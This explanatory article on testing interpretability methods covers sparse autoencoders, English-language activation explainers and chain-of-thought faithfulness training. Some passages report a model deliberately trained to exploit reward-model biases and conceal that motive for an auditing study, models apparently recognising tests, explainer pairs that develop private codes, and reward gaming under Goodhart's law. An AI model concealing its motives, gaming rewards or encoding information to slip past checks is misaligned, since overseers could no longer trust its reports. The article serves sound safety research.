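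A value in the tail of the histogram isn't proof of X-hacking, because an honest analyst can land there by chance. The histogram also depends on which models the reviewer's search covers. It would still help readers when nobody suspects dishonesty, since it shows how much the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Sharma and colleagues present no cases of X-hacking in published work, so how common it is remains unknown.

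*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examines the whole group of equally accurate models. One of its tests takes pairs of models that agree on the most important feature, changes that feature, and records how often both predictions move in the same direction. Two models could both rank height as the most important feature for predicting heart disease and still fail this test, because one predicts a higher risk for taller people and the other a lower risk.

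## Explainers trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. The activation represents what the network has computed up to that point. Feature attributions don't explain activations. To explain them, researchers train autoencoders. One half of an autoencoder translates the activation into something simpler, and the other half is trained to rebuild the original numbers from the translation alone.

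The quality of the rebuilt copy then serves as a fidelity score. The usual version is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Training needs no labels and raises the score by adjusting the explainer's weights. AutoXAI had only a few settings to adjust, whereas these explainers have millions or billions of weights, which give them many more ways to reach a high score.

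### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers suspect that a language model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. It could do this by giving each concept a direction and adding up the directions of the few concepts that apply to the current word. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For an activation x, its first half produces a list of strengths z, most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each strength by a learned direction d and adds the results, plus a constant b:

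x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training looks for the strengths and directions that minimise the average of:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by λ. Newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active directions instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several designs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each activation had 2,304 numbers, and each autoencoder had 73,728 directions, of which about 80 to 320 were active at a time.

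Neither term in the training objective measures meaning. After training, a person or a language model names each direction by finding what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that directions nobody could interpret would meet the training objective equally well.

The sparsity penalty can also hide a concept that the model represents. Suppose a model has one direction for "animal" and another, at right angles to it, for "dog", and a text about a dog activates both with strength 1. An autoencoder that has learned the two directions separately incurs a penalty of 2λ for that text. If it replaces "dog" with a single direction halfway between the two, it can rebuild the same activation using only that direction, with strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction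 is perfect either way, so training pushes the autoencoder toward the merged direction. The "animal" direction now responds to cats and horses but not to dogs, and someone inspecting it might conclude that the model doesn't treat dogs as animals. Researchers call this feature absorption. Korznikov and colleagues list it among the known faults of sparse autoencoders, along with feature hedging, in which an autoencoder with too few directions mixes correlated concepts together.

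### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model's activations, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four leading sparse autoencoder designs on these activations and set each one to the correct number of directions and the correct sparsity, which are also unknown for a real model.

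In the simpler version, every direction appeared equally often. Three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of these, BatchTopK, came close to 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions per activation, found 99.9 per cent of the true directions.

In the more realistic version, a few directions appeared often and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the directions and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Much of this gap follows from the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose. The most common 9 per cent of directions account for about 59 per cent of all appearances, so an autoencoder can score respectably by finding only those. This bias is awkward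 for safety researchers because the concepts that matter most to them, such as an intention to deceive, might appear only rarely.

TopK's success in the simplified set-up shows that not every design has this fault. On real activations, however, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK had no clear advantage over partly random versions of itself, and they attribute its earlier success to the simplification.

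### Random directions that score nearly as well

On real activations, researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction and by three other measures. For interpretability, one language model describes what a direction responds to, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 text passages activate it. For probing, a simple classifier tries to recognise a concept such as positive sentiment from only the most useful direction, where guessing would score 0.50. For editing, an evaluator copies the strengths of directions from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

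If these measures detect real features, an autoencoder that can't learn its features should do badly on them. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines. The first has random directions that never change. The second keeps the first half of the autoencoder random, so chance decides which texts activate each direction. The third lets the directions move but holds them near their random starting points, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The headline comparison takes the best baseline on each measure: 0.87 against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieved all three. For the BatchTopK design, the separate results were:

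| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions held near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| First half random and fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Random directions do surprisingly well at probing, probably because there are so many of them. Among 73,728 directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best one.

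The baseline that does best at editing is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two unrelated directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the random start from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and with completely fixed directions it was about 0.56. The editing test therefore seems to reward some learning. Full training also scored higher by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two models and several layers.

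The results show that a score of 0.90 on interpretability is weak evidence by itself, since an autoencoder with heavily restricted directions gets 0.87. Other researchers have found readable-looking features even in language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation, not the method, and their results don't show that sparse autoencoders learn nothing.

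### Explanations in English

A sparse autoencoder's output still needs an expert to interpret it. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, presented an autoencoder whose translation is ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with copies of the model they want to explain and train them as follows:

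1. They run the original model on a text, record the activation for one word at a chosen layer, and scale it to a standard length.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It writes four or five short snippets describing the activation.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and produces a list of numbers. It consists of the model's layers up to the chosen one, plus a final adjustment.
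4. The reward is minus the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, that is, −‖h − ĥ‖².
5. The reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

The original model stays unchanged. Without preparation, the verbalizer would produce nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off thousands of texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. The warm start alone explains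 about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-start style.

The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the reward doesn't require the explanation to make sense or to relate in meaning to the activation. They also acknowledge that Claude's guesses bring unknown biases into the explanations.

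### What the explanations have found

The explanations have nevertheless led to findings that researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in the explanations long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data.

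The team also edited explanations and watched the effect on the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation mentioned a rabbit and carrots. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

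A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. It put chocolate in recipes, for instance, because it had learned that reward models favour answers that include it, and it concealed this motive. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with the new tool succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. The researchers knew the motive in advance, so they could check the auditors' answers without relying on the explanations. When the auditors could search the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, search alone worked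 well and the explanations added nothing.

The explanations also contain many false statements. In the couplet example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check claims about the input text, and they report that a substantial share were false and that this share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details. Given a passage on Korean history, for instance, the verbalizer named a real historical source that the passage didn't include. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were also more reliable. The team advises reading the explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

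### Better reconstruction and more unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues, who have no connection to Anthropic, repeated the method on three open models and evaluated the explanations at many points during training. They used a language model to evaluate them in three ways. In the first, it saw only the explanation and answered questions about the original text. In the second, it split the explanation into claims and checked each against the text. In the third, it counted writing defects such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

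The explanations did become more informative. Lek and colleagues wrote questions about pairs of nearly identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of reinforcement, the correct answer was roughly 2 to 3 times as probable when the language model saw the right explanation as when it saw the other text's. After a few hundred updates, this ratio had risen to roughly 3 to 11, depending on the explained model.

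Meanwhile, unsupported claims and writing defects also increased. Lek and colleagues combined the two in an index:

index = ½ × (R ÷ R₀ + D ÷ D₀)

R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. The correlation between this index and the variance explained was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B.

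These correlations don't show that one quantity causes the other, because any two quantities that climb steadily during training will correlate. R rose by at most 11 percentage points, while writing defects seem to have roughly doubled, so the defects probably account for most of the rise in the index. The figures do show that a developer watching only the variance explained would have seen steady improvement while the explanations became less reliable and harder to read. Anthropic's team, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. The difference may come from the models or from how each group counted.

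Lek and colleagues propose a different reward. Under the original one, the reconstructor's best strategy is to aim at the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. If every activation has length 1 and that average is μ, the smallest expected error is:

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The average is zero, so the smallest expected error is 2. If the verbalizer correctly describes the activation as "horizontal", that rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero and the error is still 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

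Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added and has it remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" identifies it as "right" and lowers the error. The reward adds up this reduction in error over many noise levels. In the table, "released" means the explainers that Anthropic published, and "repeated" means Lek and colleagues' own run of the same method.

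| Explained model | Explainer | Correct continuation chosen from ten (higher is better) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (lower is better) | Writing defects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 98.0% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 96.6% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
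| Gemma-3-12B | Repeated | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Repeated | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Two larger released explainers, for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, had error rates of about 76 per cent. So a reader can use an explanation to pick the right continuation of a text almost every time, even when most of the explanation's claims lack support.

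Some of those claims may still be true of the model. If a model predicts that the next line of a poem will mention a rabbit, an explanation that mentions this prediction has no support in the text so far. The check can't distinguish such true claims from invented ones. But it also flagged clear errors, such as three different wrong "real" names that the Qwen explainer gave for one singer.

Flow-NLA reduced the problem, but at least 60 per cent of its claims still lacked support. It was also slightly worse than the repeated method at predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a request. Lek and colleagues note that their reward still doesn't require claims to be true, and that some differences between the runs were unrelated to the reward.

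### Starting from false statements

If the reward doesn't require explanations to be true, any truth in them must come from somewhere else, most likely the warm start. A study that Lek and colleagues cite tested this by using false statements for the warm start. The experimenters ran Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, but asked Claude to write statements that were related to each text and entirely false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

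After the warm start, the autoencoder trained on false statements explained 33 per cent of the variance, compared with 61 per cent for one trained in the normal way. Reinforcement nearly closed the gap:

| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Accurate claims before reinforcement | Accurate claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

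The study uses "plausible" to mean accurate about the text, not convincing to a reader. Nearly all of both explainers' claims were wrong by this measure, and the explainer that started from normal guesses became less accurate during reinforcement. The scores of 0.70 and 0.68 alone gave no sign that one explainer was about ten times as accurate as the other.

Reinforcement does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, all of Claude's guesses ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped it within 100 updates. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it didn't help the reconstructor, and it took up part of a limit of 150 tokens (words or word fragments). False statements that vary with the text can remain, because the reconstructor can learn from them.

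The study used one small model and a reduced training set, and larger explainers seem to do better. It quotes Anthropic's figures for its Opus 4.6 explainer, which was accurate on 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent about named things and 24 per cent about details. That explainer's variance explained was 0.61, lower than that of either small explainer.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

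These results arise partly because a guess can get most of its score from a few correct words, even when the rest is wrong. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when instructed to lie, and that word is very useful to the reconstructor. When the experimenters trained another version using only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with that word, it still explained 67 per cent of the variance.

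There is also a more general reason. Imagine a verbalizer that writes "a text about ships" for every recipe and "a text about dogs" for every film review. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn that "ships" means recipes, and the two would score just as well as an honest pair. The same holds for any reversible rewriting of texts, written σ. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, and define a second pair by:

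V′(h) = σ(V(h)) and R′(t) = R(σ⁻¹(t))

The second reconstructor undoes the rewriting before it reads the text, so R′(V′(h)) = R(V(h)) for every activation h, and the two pairs get identical rewards even though only the first uses words in their ordinary sense. The warm start leads training to the first pair, and the penalty for drifting from that start helps keep it there. L2X was also free to use an arbitrary code, and it signalled a digit through the position of a single pixel.

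Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying a state, which means giving enough information to pick it out, and saying what the state does. In their example, an explanation says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

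Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that seems to contradict this. When they deleted single claims from explanations, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor that responds to closeness of subject would produce this same order, because true claims are the closest. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, so the test doesn't measure the effect of claims about the model's reasoning, which are what people want the tool for.

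They prefer tests that change the model's state and observe the result. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature that appeared to stand for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had meant something else, the model would not have given that answer. The rabbit and mouse experiment is the same kind of test, and its support for the explanation it examined comes from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score.

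Anthropic reports that explanations of a model's internal activity suggested the model knew it was being tested on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. This is good evidence that some internal state differs between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only tracked artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would behave in the same way, so the results don't establish that the model believes anything about being tested.

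A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so its answers may also draw on that knowledge rather than on the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied two older methods that answer questions about activations. On a standard set of factual questions with the language model Llama 3, the better method was right 64 per cent of the time, and so was Llama 3 when given the original text and no activations. In a further experiment, when the verbalizer had knowledge that the explained model lacked, it tended to use that knowledge in its answers.

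Anthropic's verbalizers start as copies of the model they explain, so the two contain almost all the same information. In the test with the hidden motive, the verbalizer was a copy of the model that had learned to exploit reward models. Some of its explanation could therefore have come from its own weights instead of from the activation it was given. This may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, because the information is in the explained model either way, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know what the model was computing at a particular word.

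### Checking claims one at a time

One remedy is to stop scoring whole explanations and test each claim. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changes a single claim to a false alternative and measures how much the reconstruction suffers. For an explanation z containing a claim c:

grounding of c = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Here r is the reconstruction score, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If an explanation said that a film review complains about the film's length, the test might change "length" to "soundtrack". If the score barely changed, the explanation's high score would be no evidence for the claim about length.

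Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from Anthropic's released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had an average r of 0.84, and changing a claim lowered r by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 per cent of the claims, or 4.2 per cent with a looser threshold of 0.02. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing an explanation left most of its score intact, but hiding its content words destroyed the score. The explainer therefore seems to convey the gist of a text and to fill in the details with little help from the activation.

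Grounded claims can also be false. Dingeto built artificial stories from a template, so that the content of every activation was known, and trained small autoencoders on them. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false words that the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto exposed the codes with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. Grounding for the coded words fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, but held up for true claims. EVAL-X is based on the same idea of using a separate network to read the explanation.

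Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. These tests would detect a code based on odd phrasing or word order, but they might well miss one made of ordinary false statements, because a false statement keeps its meaning when translated.

Dingeto tried two ways of making grounding the new reward. Both raised the training score, but an independent check of individual claims showed no improvement. In a clear case of Goodhart's law, the verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

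### Rewarding accuracy about the text

Developers can also reward the verbalizer for matching the original text, which they have during training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recreate a text from the activation that the text produced. The reward is higher when a second model can answer questions from the recreated text and when the names and numbers in that text match the original.

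On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the explainer invented a wrong name for the patient 10 per cent of the time. Three other methods, which train a model to answer questions about activations directly, did so 87 to 99 per cent of the time. But the explainer gave the correct name only 3 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to leave names out. The new reward doesn't explain the low rate of invented names, which was 6 per cent before the reward was introduced.

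After four rounds of tuning, the share of questions that the second model could answer had risen from 0.46 to 0.61, but the share of outputs dominated by repeated phrases had also risen, from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent. On the patients' notes, accuracy about the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 per cent, which is what a model scores without seeing anything. The reward was based on questions about gist, details and names, and results got worse on whatever those questions seldom covered.

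Even a perfect version would be of limited use, because it would reproduce the input, which the user already has. It would show that the activation preserves the text, but not what the model computes from it.

### Making the explained model easier to read

Dingeto's own remedy is to train the explained model. The method, RECAP, chooses some content in advance, such as whether certain words have appeared recently, and adds simple linear readers that must predict it from the model's activations. Training then minimises:

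language-modelling loss + w × loss of the linear readers

The weight w sets how much the added task counts. The readers work directly on the activation, so there is no intermediate text in which a private code could develop.

In the artificial stories, verbalizers trained on such a model stated the chosen content correctly nearly every time, and the codes disappeared. The gain was smaller on Pythia-160M, a small real language model, where 44 per cent of the context words the verbalizer named were correct, compared with 6 per cent for an ordinary version of the model. A new linear reader, trained afterwards as an independent check, was much more reliable. Given a true and a false claim, it ranked the true one higher about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent with the ordinary model.

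The difference grew when Dingeto simulated an attacker who swaps a true word in an explanation for a false one, choosing the swap that keeps the reconstruction score highest. The attacker avoided about 87 per cent of the usual drop in the score. The linear reader still ranked the true word above the false one 95 per cent of the time on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model. The attacker can edit the explanation but not the activation, so a check that reads the activation is much harder to fool if the activation holds the content in a readable form.

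RECAP can also reach a low loss without making activations easier to read. This happened when Dingeto trained the readers to track 512 words at once. Most words are absent from most texts, so the readers could do well by always predicting "absent". Only the independent reader revealed the problem, and reweighting the loss fixed it.

The protection covers only the content that the developer chose. For words outside the chosen set, the RECAP model was no easier to check than the ordinary one. RECAP is therefore most useful for questions a developer can foresee, whereas an explanation in English is appealing because it might mention something nobody thought to ask about. Adding the protection to a finished model requires further training, and it wears off within a few hundred steps if later training leaves out the readers. RECAP also shows only what an activation contains. When Dingeto replaced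 the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed, so the model hardly used the information it was storing.

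## Training language models to pass tests of their own explanations

A language model can also explain its own answers, without a second network to translate its activations into text. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes it as a boon for safety researchers, who can read it to check on a model. Reading it only helps if the text reflects how the model reaches its answers.

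A developer can score a model's explanations for faithfulness and train the model to raise the score. Unlike asking the model to revise a draft, training changes the weights, which also produce the model's answers. The score can therefore rise because the model explains itself more accurately, or because it behaves in ways that make the test easier to pass.

### How to score stated reasoning

Several tests damage the reasoning and ask for the answer again. If the model relies on what it wrote, the damage should make its original answer less likely. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use four alterations from earlier work:

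- Early answering cuts off a third of the reasoning.
- Adding a mistake replaces a word with its opposite and has the model write the rest again.
- Filler replaces the whole text with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part without changing its meaning and has the model write the rest again.

Each score compares two probabilities:

score = P(original answer, intact reasoning) − P(original answer, altered reasoning)

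Higher is better, except for paraphrasing, where the score should be close to zero because the meaning stays the same.

Suppose a model reads the film review from earlier and writes three steps: the review praises the acting, it calls the film warm, and its complaint about length is minor. The model then answers "positive" with probability 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.60 when dots replace the reasoning, the filler score is 0.30. If it falls only to 0.88, the score is 0.02, so the model hardly needed the text. The text could still be accurate, since the model may have weighed the review this way before writing anything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an answer depends on the explanation from whether the explanation reflects how the model decided, and damaging the text tests only the first.

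CC-SHAP, another kind of test, uses Shapley values to measure how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the reasoning, then compares the two patterns. If "warm" contributes most to the answer but "long" contributes most to the reasoning, the score is low.

Martin Tutek and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that changes the weights. For each step of the reasoning, the evaluator trains a copy of the model until the step's main words become unlikely, with a penalty for changing how the copy handles other text. The evaluator then asks the copy the original question. Sun and colleagues score the result as:

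weight-based score = steps whose removal changes the answer ÷ all steps

The score is 1/3 if removing the step about acting changes the verdict on the film but removing either of the other two steps doesn't. This test comes closer to the model's internals, but it takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering. It can only remove knowledge that the text mentions, so it would miss a bias that the model never states. It also works poorly for arithmetic, because a copy that has unlearned a number or a plus sign may fail at unrelated sums.

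In a cue test, the evaluator adds something to the question that might sway the model, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and checks whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue. Sun and colleagues leave these tests out because the result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as a mention.

### Training on one score and measuring the others

Sun and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the remaining scores when a developer trains on one of them. Their framework, FaithMATE, works as follows:

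1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The researchers score every chain with one test, which supplies the target score.
3. They pair the highest-scoring chain for each question with the lowest-scoring one.
4. They train the model either to imitate the better chain or to prefer it to the worse one.
5. They measure the target score and the held-out scores on test questions.

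The preference version uses a method called direct preference optimization, or DPO. Write w for the better chain and l for the worse one, P for the probability that the model in training gives to a chain, and P₀ for the probability that the original model gave it. Training minimises:

−log σ(β × [log(P(w) ÷ P₀(w)) − log(P(l) ÷ P₀(l))])

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the trained model becomes more likely than the original model to produce w and less likely to produce l. Faithfulness affects the loss only through the choice of w and l, so any flaw in the test carries over into the training data.

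The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice question sets, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). Sun and colleagues trained on each of the four corruption tests and on the weight-based test. CC-SHAP takes about five minutes per question, so they kept it as a held-out score. Other researchers do train on information flow. Sun and colleagues cite, for example, a 2026 method by Max Höth and colleagues that manipulates a network's attention and uses reinforcement learning to encourage faithful reasoning.

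### Which gains carried over

Training usually raised the score it targeted, in 29 of 30 cases with DPO and 26 of 30 with imitation. Held-out scores were less predictable. In the table, a case is one combination of model, training method, target score and held-out score, and any increase counts as an improvement.

| Target score | Held-out scores | Improved on OpenBookQA | Improved on LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
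| A corruption test | The other corruption tests | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| A corruption test | The weight-based test | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| The weight-based test | The corruption tests and CC-SHAP | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |

By chance, about 36 of every 72 cases would improve. Only modestly more than that improved between one corruption test and another, while 40 of 48 cases improved on the weight-based test across the two datasets.

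Sun and colleagues conclude that the weight-based test is the more reliable target. They suggest this is because reasoning that passes it also passes the corruption tests in roughly 95 per cent of cases. Chains chosen by the weight-based test would then mostly do well on the other tests too.

The advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Sun and colleagues left out one LogiQA run, in which a model was trained by imitation on the weight-based test, because its corruption scores were exceptionally poor, but they kept the matching runs for the corruption targets. In the omitted run, only one of five held-out scores improved, by 0.0001. With that run included, training on the weight-based test improved 48 of 60 held-out scores, or 80 per cent. Training on the corruption tests improved 178 of 240, or 74 per cent, counting CC-SHAP and the weight-based test.

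Most of the gains were also small. Averaged over all the scores, DPO added 0.020 and imitation 0.013. Direct training on the weight-based test raised that score by 0.048 on OpenBookQA and 0.032 on LogiQA. In chains of ten steps, a gain of 0.048 means about one more decisive step in every two chains. Training on filler raised the weight-based score on OpenBookQA by 0.040, over 80 per cent of the gain from direct training, with a tiny fraction of the compute. Training on added mistakes raised it by only 0.010.

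Sun and colleagues checked two of their six pairings of model and dataset by resampling the test questions. In each pairing, 43 of 50 changes were too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but some of those changes were decreases. For example, training Gemma on early answering with DPO lowered its weight-based score on LogiQA by 0.066.

### Why the scores conflict

If all the tests measured faithfulness well, and training made the reasoning more faithful, the scores should rise together. The mixed results suggest that at least some of the gains came from properties that affect scores on one test but not another. Sun and colleagues say the corruption tests aren't interchangeable measures of a single quality. They treat every score as a proxy and don't claim to have validated any.

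The clearest conflict is between adding mistakes and paraphrasing. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues point out that a model scores well on paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the text changes, but scores well on the other corruption tests by changing it. A model could therefore do well on those other tests just by changing its answer more readily whenever the text is altered.

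An experiment with merged models gives some support to this worry. Sun and colleagues combined pairs of trained models by adding up the changes that training had made to their weights. For Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, one of the pairs gave:

| Version of the model | Early answering (higher is better) | Adding a mistake (higher is better) | Filler (higher is better) | Paraphrasing (best at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
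| Untrained | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| The two merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The merged model's answers depend much more on its reasoning but are somewhat less stable when that reasoning is reworded. All six merged pairs scored further from zero on paraphrasing than the untrained model, including the three pairs that contained a model trained on paraphrasing. Damaging the reasoning still changed the answers far more than rewording it did, so the merged models didn't simply react to every change. But a developer who looked only at early answering and filler would have missed the loss of stability.

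### When the reasoning merely fits the answer better

Sun and colleagues also read the Qwen2.5-7B chains whose scores had risen most. When scores rose on several corruption tests, it was usually because the reasoning better supported the chosen answer. This is often an improvement, since a reader can't learn much from reasoning that points to a different answer.

One question asked what would stop a car quicker and offered wheels with wet, worn, "off" or missing brake pads. Before training, the model reasoned that dry pads give the most friction, then wrongly chose the wet ones. After training, it chose the wet ones again but falsely claimed that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning could accurately describe how the model reached its answer from a false premise, but the score could rise just as much if the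 model had invented the claim to fit its answer.

Another question asked how people can see that fur colour is inherited, and the right answer was that kittens look like their parents. The original reasoning began with the statement that parents pass on their fur colour, which nearly gives away the answer, and then discussed the options. The trained model discussed the options before choosing one, and its early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues count the original reasoning as a justification written after the decision. However, a model that reaches its answer early and reports it early is describing its reasoning accurately. Moving the decisive statement into the part that the test cuts off raises the score even if the model decides no later than before.

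In the eight cases where the gains were specific to adding mistakes, training had mainly shortened the reasoning, from an average of 899 characters to 730. Shorter reasoning is easier to read, but cutting redundant sentences also gives the model fewer chances to recover from a planted mistake.

The trained models also got better at answering the questions, and their accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points. Sun and colleagues measure every gain against the untrained model, so part of a higher score on the explanation tests may come from greater skill or confidence on this kind of question. This can't account for all the gains, because accuracy on LogiQA barely changed on average.

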